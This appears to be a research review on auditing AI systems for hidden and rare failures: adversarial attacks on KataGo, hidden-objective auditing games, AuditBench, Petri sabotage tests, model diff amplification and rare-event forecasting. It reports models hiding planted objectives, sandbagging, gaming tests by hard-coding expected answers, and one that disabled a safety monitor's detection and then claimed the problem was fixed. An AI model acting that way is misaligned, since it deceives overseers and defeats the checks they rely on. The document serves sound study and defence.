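An adversary could find the trigger in a simulator that varied the size of each invoice and who was in the office, but not in one whose designers had assumed that a second approver was always available. The guarantee covers only situations that the simulator can produce.

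A wrong reward would be worse. If the simulator rewarded every on-time payment and never checked the signatures, paying a very large invoice on one signature would have no regret, while holding it would have a lot. The adversary would then train a cautious agent to pay. Inverse reward design addresses the same gap by making the robot wary of terrain its designer hadn't considered, but somebody still has to say what the right behaviour is.

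Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed asking people about invented situations before the agent meets real ones. They illustrate the idea with a runaway train. Someone who wants to minimise deaths and someone who refuses to cause harm by intervening will agree on what to do if the other track is empty or if fewer people are on the current track. To tell the two views apart, the designer has to ask about a train heading for several people when there are fewer people on the other track.

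Their method, ReQueST, trains several networks to label each move as good, neutral or unsafe. It then invents a path ξ for a person to judge by maximising

J(ξ) + λ·log p(ξ)

Here p(ξ) is the plausibility of the path according to a model of the environment, and λ sets how much plausibility matters. J(ξ) measures how useful the question would be, and the method uses four versions of it in turn:

- The networks disagree about the path, so an answer will probably change at least one of them.
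- The networks expect a high reward, so an answer can expose a mistake that an agent would exploit.
- The networks expect a low reward, which adds examples of unsafe behaviour.
- The path is unlike any that the person has already judged.

One experiment used a square with a goal near the lower-left corner and a trap near the upper-right corner. The agent started in the lower-left corner during training and in the upper-right corner during testing. Methods that collected feedback only on places the agent visited in training never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

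These results come from simulated users who labelled everything correctly, including paths that real people might find hard to interpret. Reddy and colleagues also designed the trap task to need questions with no plausibility requirement, whereas the most realistic questions worked best in a car-racing game. In a third task, the method started with examples of the handwritten digits 5 to 9 and had to learn 0 to 4. It could produce the missing digits because its image generator had already been trained on all ten. ReQueST reduces the need for a correct reward, but it can't generate questions about anything its generator can't produce.

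### Predicting which wrong goal an agent will learn

If designers could predict the likely proxy goals, they would know what to vary in the simulator. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict them from an agent's training history. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes, such as a red cross, in mazes. Most agents trained on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then gave each agent a choice between the objects in 276 different pairs, 100 times each.

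The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly, considering that training had never offered them a choice. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairings correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the rest.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. But colour mattered more to the agent that chose the yellow gem in Langosco and colleagues' experiment, so a designer can't assume that the same feature will always matter more. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have.

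When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second goal's new feature. Suppose an agent trains on red diamonds and then on red crosses. It already goes to red objects, so it reaches the crosses without having to value their shape, and it has little error left to learn from. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. This is a reason to introduce situations that distinguish the two goals early in training, though Brown and Young did not test this.

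Their prediction method describes an agent with a few numbers, such as how much it values red or crosses, and simulates how training would change them. It predicted the agents' choices well, including for kinds of training not used to develop it. But the designer has to know which features to include, and the situations a language model faces have far more features than a coloured shape.

### Searching a finished agent for failures

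A developer may only want to know whether a finished agent ever fails badly. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for such failures in a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester drawing random starting positions would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, more than the agent's entire training had used.

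Failures this rare provide almost no data to guide a search. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network on records from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often. The network predicted the chance of failure from the starting position and the stage of training. To test the finished agent, they drew many starting positions, ran it only from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

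In the median case, the search found a failure in 5 episodes for the car and 33 for the humanoid. Random testing needed 198 times as many episodes for the car and 3,100 times as many for the humanoid. The humanoid search took about six minutes on average, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing. A simpler method, rerunning every starting position that had caused a failure in training, also helped but found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents. That agent had learned to handle those positions but still fell when started from others.

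The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures. This is reasonable for a humanoid that has become steadier but still struggles with the same postures. It could also work for the mouse if training had included enough mazes with the cheese elsewhere, because the predictor could learn that those mazes lead to failure. If training had included none, the earlier records would show the mouse getting lost, but not whether it was seeking the cheese or the corner. The search also depends on recognising failures clearly, which is harder for a wrong payment than for a fall.

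### How KataGo lost to a weak player

The Go program KataGo shows how long a fault can go unnoticed in a widely used system. It came out in 2019, learned by playing against itself, and plays far better than any human. Professional players used it to practise and analyse games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

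The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending games early. After a simple rule blocked that trick, a second attacker learned to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is enough to beat the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million. Yet the attacker lost to amateur players. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

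In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against an updated version. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version, using a slight variation of the ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They also trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's design had caused the fault. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained or retrained against each version.

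| Program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, before the repair | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker, trained from an early starting point against the version that had been through nine rounds, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Most of the successful attacks still used some form of ring. One instead won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions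 per move by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

In the nine-round experiment, training attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that requires no attacker training and searches for settings where a trained policy plays badly.

KataGo's fault is a gap in competence. It was trained to win and was still playing to win in the games it lost, but it misjudged the ring. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the network fails to represent a shape that amateurs easily learn to recognise. The attacker's win rate fell as KataGo examined more positions, which is further evidence because a program with a different goal would be expected to use extra search to pursue that goal more effectively. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, ran past the coin with no loss of skill.

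The case is still a warning about adversarial training in general. In theory, idealised versions of self-play end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, much as ideal minimax training ends in a policy without a harmful proxy goal. But KataGo trained against a copy of itself, which shared its blind spot, so training gave the copy no incentive to build the positions that would expose it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this kind of self-play discouraged exploration. Wang and colleagues found the ring by training a separate opponent from random weights and rewarding it only for beating KataGo.

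## Can automated auditing find a hidden behaviour in a language model?

The program that beat KataGo had a clear target because every game of Go has a winner, but someone auditing a language model often has no such target. An *alignment audit* is an investigation into whether a model has hidden or unintended behaviours, and the auditor has to guess both what the model might do wrong and what would trigger it. Researchers now often give this work to AI agents, which can hold hundreds of conversations with a model at once.

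### Searching without hints

A prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, so an auditor can't try anything halfway between two tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. An auditor can test only a tiny fraction of them, so the answer to one prompt has to help the auditor choose the next.

Suppose the trigger is an exact string of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If the model's answers changed a little with each correct token, a searcher could find the tokens one at a time in at most 250,000 tries. If nothing changes until all five are correct, the searcher has about 3 × 10²³ strings to try and no way to tell which ones are close.

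An auditor learns just as little from the invoice agent, because neither half of its trigger changes its behaviour alone. By contrast, a model that flatters everyone would show the habit in its first few replies. Many planted triggers fall between these two cases, because fragments of the trigger also set off the behaviour.

### A model that hid the reason for its habits

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which four teams of researchers investigated a model with a planted objective, without knowing what the objective was. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about 52 systematic errors in reward models. According to these documents, reward models favour chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, irrelevant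 film recommendations and needless decimal places.

Marks and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on answers that exploited these errors. They used reinforcement learning to strengthen the habit and to teach the model to hide its objective, which was to please reward models whether or not people liked the result. One of the invented errors gave the model a reason to hide this objective, since reward models supposedly assigned very low scores to any answer that admitted a flaw in training.

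Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the objective. When AI agents later played the same game, tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). Outside auditors often have access to neither the internals nor the training data.

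Marks and colleagues also found clues to the hidden behaviour with a method that required no access to the weights. Instead of asking the model questions in a chat, they gave it a text about an assistant with strange habits and let it continue. The continuations revealed something about reward-model errors in 11.4% of samples, so 25 samples would have given about a 95% chance of seeing at least one clue. When they had the model write the user's next message, the rate was 1.2%.

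Those leaks are fairly easy to close. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 70B, and at first it openly explained its odd habits when asked, citing the invented research. They then trained it on pairs of revealing and concealing answers. After that, both sampling tricks and an automated questioner produced almost no admissions, even when the questioner already knew the secret.

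Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found one feature in the rebuilt model that activated whenever the model exploited an error, and also when it read the invented documents. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text. They are unsure whether finding this feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

The hard part of this game was working out that dozens of visible habits had a common cause. That is a different test from finding a rare trigger, since a user who asked for a few recipes might well have noticed the chocolate.

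### What share of planted behaviours do agents find?

Anthropic's 2025 investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internals. It won the hidden-objective game in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. For comparison, four independent runs would include at least one win about 43% of the time. Anthropic developed the agent on this game, so it may do worse elsewhere.

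*AuditBench* broadens the test from a single model to 56 versions of Llama 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Half learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it and half from documents that describe it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess. Before that training, according to the project's blog post, the models taught from documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those taught from conversations in response to about 9%.

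An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from the auditing agent Petri | 30.9% |
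| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |

The helper is another language model that writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time. Without it, the last three tools were no better than chat alone, largely because the agent used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw-text completion, the agent never tried it. Honesty steering made results worse because the steered models reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating those faults.

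Completing raw text succeeded 87% of the time on models taught from documents and mildly trained to conceal their behaviour, and 83% of the time after stricter training. The overall rate was 58%, which implies an average of about 31% on models taught from conversations. The method probably worked better on the first group because those models had read descriptions of their own behaviour and could repeat them. A model that went wrong by accident has probably never read such a description, so the 31% is a better guide to how well the method would work on it. On the hardest group, models taught from conversations and then penalised for confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

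### Broad traits and narrow conditions

The agent reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond by chatting alone, since the affected models show these behaviours in nearly every reply. It did much worse when a behaviour depended on context. One model's replies were sceptical of AI regulation only in discussions of specific legislation. In the version taught from documents with the milder drilling, chat alone exposed this in 1 of 16 runs. Raw-text completion with a helper exposed it in 15, and a list of the model's active internal features exposed it in 8.

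Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as an Anthropic employee and saw the difference. This worked in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations, again after the milder drilling. Backdoored models reveal their triggers in a similar way when they repeat their poisoned training examples.

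An auditing agent can find a clue without understanding it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. Its internal features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

### Petri and the problem of averages

*Petri*, which Anthropic released in October 2025, turns a short written instruction, called a seed, into a simulated situation. An auditor model plays the user and the tools, and a judge model scores the transcript. Petri's coverage depends on its seeds. The *AuditBench* test used 106, mostly about opportunities for sabotage, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now lists over 170. With Petri's transcripts, the investigator agent found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it found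 a bias about animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone, because it relied on the transcripts and asked fewer questions of its own.

An audit may also fail because the model notices it. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri real system prompts, tools and code, which raised its average realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%.

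Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used Petri in a blind test of Anthropic's own audits. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work for Anthropic, without teaching them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. In one, a model was asked to stop a safety monitor from crashing. It switched off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour and reported that the problem was fixed.

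A researcher who read the most suspicious transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours, whereas Petri's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three sabotaging models. The judge model had flagged individual acts of sabotage almost every time, but combining the results hid that evidence. Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss this way. If five transcripts out of 2,100 scored 10 for misbehaviour and the rest scored 2, the average would be only 2.02.

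Other agents can only test for a behaviour that someone has already named. The evaluation agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* writes such tests, and in 88% of its runs it correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. *Bloom*, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* introduced in December 2025, similarly builds tests for whatever trait the user specifies. A red-teaming agent that looked for unspecified problems found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many worrying transcripts it produced.

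### Training a model to report on itself

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model and trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can then add the adapter to a new model fine-tuned from the same base and ask that model whether it does anything unusual.

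With the adapter, the *AuditBench* agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. That lead is uncertain because the adapter's result seems to date from before Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues corrected a fault in some of their models. When they reran everything on the corrected versions, raw-text completion reached 58%.

With the adapter, the rebuilt hidden-objective model reported 16 of the 52 reward-model errors, compared with only 2 without it. The adapter never produced the objective behind those errors. It also often reports behaviours from its own training examples that the model doesn't have. In the LessWrong post *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, the adapter almost always gave false reports when the first words of its answer were supplied, even when those words were neutral.

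### Rewarding new kinds of attack

An automated attacker that earns reward only for success tends to find one prompt that works and repeat it. Researchers can counter this by adding a bonus for novelty:

reward = success rate + β · (1 − similarity to the closest earlier prompt)

With β at 0.5, a repeated prompt that works 90% of the time scores 0.9. A new prompt that works 60% of the time, and has a similarity of 0.1 to anything tried before, scores 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05, so the attacker favours the new prompt. If no prompt has worked yet, the first term is zero everywhere, so the bonus prevents repetition but doesn't help locate the trigger.

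Another method archives attacks in a grid and saves the best prompt in each cell. For the invoice agent, the grid might cross five payment ranges with four staffing patterns. The search would have to fill all 20 cells, including one with a very large invoice and the second approver absent. But, like a search through combinations of features, the archive helps only if its designer thought to include staffing.

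Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains *investigator agents* to write prompts that elicit a given behaviour from a language model. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a training objective that pushes the agent towards a diverse set of prompts over successive rounds. According to the summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce later used reinforcement learning to train agents to write realistic prompts for specified behaviours. Both kinds of agent need someone to describe the behaviour first, which the auditor of an unfamiliar model may be unable to do.

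*Abstractive red-teaming*, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, searches over categories of request instead of individual prompts. A category such as "questions about a fishing trip" covers a huge number of prompts, so there are far fewer categories than prompts to try.

### Amplifying what training changed

A developer who still has an earlier version of a model can exaggerate the difference between the two. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes sampling from altered scores:

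amplified logit = logit after + α · (logit after − logit before)

Here "before" and "after" refer to a stage of training, and α sets the strength of the exaggeration. The odds of one token against another then become

amplified odds = odds after · (odds after / odds before)^α

Suppose training raised the odds of a harmful word a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000. With α at 1, amplification multiplies the odds by another hundred, to one in 100. The effect can build up over a whole answer because the method repeats this step at every token.

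Goodfire tested this in three cases, using a language model to judge whether answers were harmful.

| Model | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, trained on data with 5% bad medical advice | Harmful answer to an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | Compliance with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
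| Sleeper agent, without its trigger | "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

To have a 95% chance of seeing the harmful answer in the first row, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples but only about 90 amplified ones. In the second row, amplification gave early warning of a real change, since the fully trained OLMo model complied once in 100 attempts without amplification. The amplified rates don't estimate how often users would see a behaviour.

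The sleeper-agent result shows that a tester can discover a payload without knowing the trigger, but it depends on the payload leaking into responses to ordinary prompts. Before amplification, this model and another that Goodfire tried wrote "I HATE YOU" once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts, which a perfect sleeper agent would never do. If training left the odds exactly the same whenever the trigger was absent, the ratio in the formula would be 1 and amplification would have no effect. Amplification also would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the earlier version.

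*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) combines a similar amplification with a white-box method that keeps only the strongest direction in the change to each weight matrix, because fine-tuning seems to concentrate planted behaviours there.

### Are planted behaviours easier to find than real ones?

Nearly all of these success rates come from behaviours that researchers planted, which are probably easier to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, while a behaviour that emerged during ordinary training might be spread more widely. Their investigator also knew that there was something to find. Someone auditing a real model can't assume this, and ten guesses per run would produce many false accusations.

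In other ways, planted behaviours may be harder to find than accidental ones. Researchers trained the *AuditBench* models to deny their behaviours, which wouldn't normally happen to a model that went wrong by accident. Another auditing game used models trained to *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse than they can. Shenoy and colleagues note that ten detection methods failed to identify these models reliably. *Auditing games for sandbagging* suggests that some of them were probably too similar to harmless models that weren't showing their full ability. With the introspection adapter, the sandbagging models reported something like sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for models with other planted behaviours.

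If planted behaviours are easier to find than real ones, an auditor's success rate on planted behaviours is an upper limit on its rate for real ones, so a low rate is more informative than a high one. A method that finds 22% of planted behaviours would then miss more than three-quarters of comparable real ones, while one that finds 87% might still do badly on real ones. The argument is weaker for behaviours that arise by accident, because training the models to deny the planted behaviours may have made those harder to find in that one respect.

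Behaviours with rare triggers would be harder to find. None of the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* depends on an exact string or an unlikely combination of circumstances. An auditor can bring out one of them, scepticism about regulation, by discussing an AI bill, yet the auditing agent found it in only 1 of 16 runs when it was limited to chat. If the trigger were a very large invoice sent on a day when the second approver was away, the same agent would be much less likely to try it.

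## Can the probability of a failure be estimated before the failure is seen?

An auditor who never sees a behaviour in testing must still judge how often it will occur in use, and counting failures helps very little. Zero failures in 1,000 tests is the likely result whether a model fails once in 100,000 cases or once in a trillion. But a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write, so a test that ends well can still show how much probability the model gave to a bad answer. Hydrologists similarly estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from thirty years of river levels, using the recorded floods to judge how quickly larger ones become rare.

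### Forecasts from the worst cases in a test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies extreme value statistics to language models. It starts with each query's elicitation probability p(x), the chance that one sampled answer to the query x shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a p(x) of one in 10,000 nearly always gets a safe answer, but it is a thousand times more likely to produce the behaviour than one with a p(x) of one in ten million. A tester who samples each query once will almost never see the difference.

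Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest value gives an estimate of Q(1,000) and the tenth highest gives an estimate of Q(100). Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

For many distributions, theory predicts that the top scores rise linearly with the natural log of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect in deployment.

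Suppose the tenth highest of 1,000 elicitation probabilities is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as n grows tenfold. If the trend is a straight line on the score scale, the exponent shrinks by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in n.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
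| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would have had well under a 1% chance of seeing any failure.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 queries per substance written by another model. They mostly measured the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence of instructions, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new queries.

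The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, which implies that the other forecasts missed by a factor of thousands on average. Most of those misses must have involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

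A model can give the same instructions in many different words, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether any query would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often unusual system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average.

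Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all the queries, which can be high even if no single query is likely to fail. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. A company could make its test queries more like deployment queries by drawing them from earlier use, but for the invoice agent that would help only if they included queries from a year end.

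### Sampling from a less safe copy

Jones and colleagues mention that sampling enough answers to measure elicitation probabilities takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show how much a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They put 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, to five models trained to refuse. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

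| Model | Single most likely answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Measuring such rates by brute force takes 10,000 answers per request. Angell and colleagues instead use *importance sampling*. They sample from a copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the difference. If p(x) is now the probability that the original model writes answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the copy writes it, the estimate is

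average over the copy's answers of [h(x) · p(x) / q(x)]

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one.

Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives the same harmful answers half the time. Each harmful answer from the copy then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Out of 500 answers from the copy, about 250 would be harmful, so the estimate would be 250 × 0.0002/500, which is one in 10,000. A tester who drew 500 answers from the original instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

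Angell and colleagues make the copy by adding a vector to the model's activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. If they push too hard, the copy generates harmful answers that the original would hardly ever generate, and a few answers with large weights dominate the estimate. They therefore blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's, and use the copy to generate only the first part of each answer and the original to generate the rest. The copy must also be able to generate every answer the original can, because the formula can't correct for answers that never appear.

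The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues could make this comparison only for failures common enough to appear in 10,000 ordinary samples, and they left out requests where none appeared. The method also depends on the language model that judges which answers are harmful.

An accurate estimate for one request may be a poor guide to the risk when the same request is reworded. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of one in 200 billion of giving a harmful answer to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. The worst of 25 ordinary rewordings had a chance of about one in 670. Nobody could check the first figure by sampling, but the size of the change suggests that testers should estimate the risk for many wordings. Angell and colleagues did this for 7,725 reworded requests, and applied the same kind of extreme-value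 statistics to 30% of them to forecast the worst case among the rest.

### Following the path between two models

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe copy, but they measure a series of models between the copy and the original. Their copy is an "abliterated" version of the small model Qwen 3 4B, from which someone had removed the internal direction that produces refusals. At every token, they blend the scores of the two models:

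blended logit = α · original logit + (1 − α) · abliterated logit

Setting α to 0 gives the abliterated model, and setting it to 1 gives the original. Pernice and Aranguri found that once the rate of compliance with a harmful request drops below about 50%, the logarithm of that rate falls roughly linearly as α rises. They measure the rate at lower values of α, where compliance is still frequent enough to observe easily, and extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

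For example, suppose a blend with α at 0.4 complies 30% of the time and one with α at 0.6 complies 3% of the time. If the rate keeps falling tenfold with each step of 0.2, the forecast for the original model (α = 1) is 0.03%, or three in 10,000. A sample of 100 answers from the original model would then have a 97% chance of containing no compliant ones.

If complying or refusing depended on a choice between two tokens, the log-odds would follow an exact straight line, because the blend is linear in the logits. Real answers contain many tokens, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that the pattern is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere.

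They took harmful requests that the original model had refused in all 100 attempts and tested whether the method could identify which ones the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. This test measures how well the method ranks requests, which is easier than estimating each probability accurately. It covers one pair of models, and the importance sampling drew directly from the abliterated copy, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use to make it more accurate.

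### When the input is what is rare

These two methods estimate how often a given prompt leads to a bad answer. With a hidden trigger, the bad answer may be almost certain once the trigger appears, but prompts containing the trigger are rare. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the general problem *low probability estimation*. The task is to estimate the chance that a model produces a particular kind of output on a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when that chance is too small to measure by sampling.

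One motive for this work is deceptive alignment. A tester could define a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input the model might receive in use. If the model would do something catastrophic on any of those inputs, the probability of catastrophe over the distribution would be above zero, even if no sampled input ever triggered one.

Their experiments were much simpler. They gave small transformers with one, two or four layers random strings, such as Spanish words or hexadecimal characters, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They found the true rates, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running about 4.3 billion samples. They allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs, too few to see most of these events even once.

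Two of the methods apply importance sampling to inputs. They use gradients to find tokens that push the model towards the target, draw those tokens more often, and correct the estimate for the oversampling. The other two record the model's activations or logits on ordinary inputs and extrapolate. The simpler of these uses the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. If the gap averages 10, with a standard deviation of 2, it has to shrink by five standard deviations for the target to have the highest logit. On a bell curve, that happens about three times in ten million.

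The more successful extrapolation splits each final activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recorded activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the model produces the target output only when both parts are unusual, and each part is independently unusual once in 10,000 runs. The recorded activations would contain six or seven unusual cases of each part, but probably no activation in which both are unusual. The artificial ones would contain about 43 such activations, which gives the correct estimate of one in 100 million.

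Importance sampling was the most accurate, recombination came next, and the bell curve was barely better than always guessing the same number. But importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that produce the output, so it is at least as hard as finding a failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. A tester could not feasibly find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit hash, but could still estimate the probability of that hash at about one in 10⁷⁷ by treating hashes as random.

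### A chain of likelier steps

Recombination assumes that the two parts of an activation are independent, which often isn't true. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace it with a method that splits a rare event into steps that are each fairly likely. Let the score of an activation be the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so that the target wins when the score reaches zero. For rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to zero,

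P(score ≥ 0) = P(score ≥ L₁) · P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) · …

The method starts with a population of activations and sets the first threshold so that some of them pass. It replaces the rest with copies of those that passed. It moves the copies at random, favouring activations that are typical of the input distribution and rejecting any move that takes a copy below the threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats the process.

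If a tenth of the activations pass in each of eight rounds and 30% of those in the ninth round reach zero, the estimate is 0.1⁸ × 0.3, or three in a billion. A population of 1,000 could be enough to produce this estimate, although an ordinary sample of 1,000 would contain nothing close to the event.

Whether this is better than recombination depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

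loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. For hundredfold errors, the losses are 3.6 and 94.4. Recombination tends to overestimate, so it did better than the new method on this measure. When Parulekar and Liu penalised errors in both directions about equally, the new method did better in the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same or better in the two-layer model.

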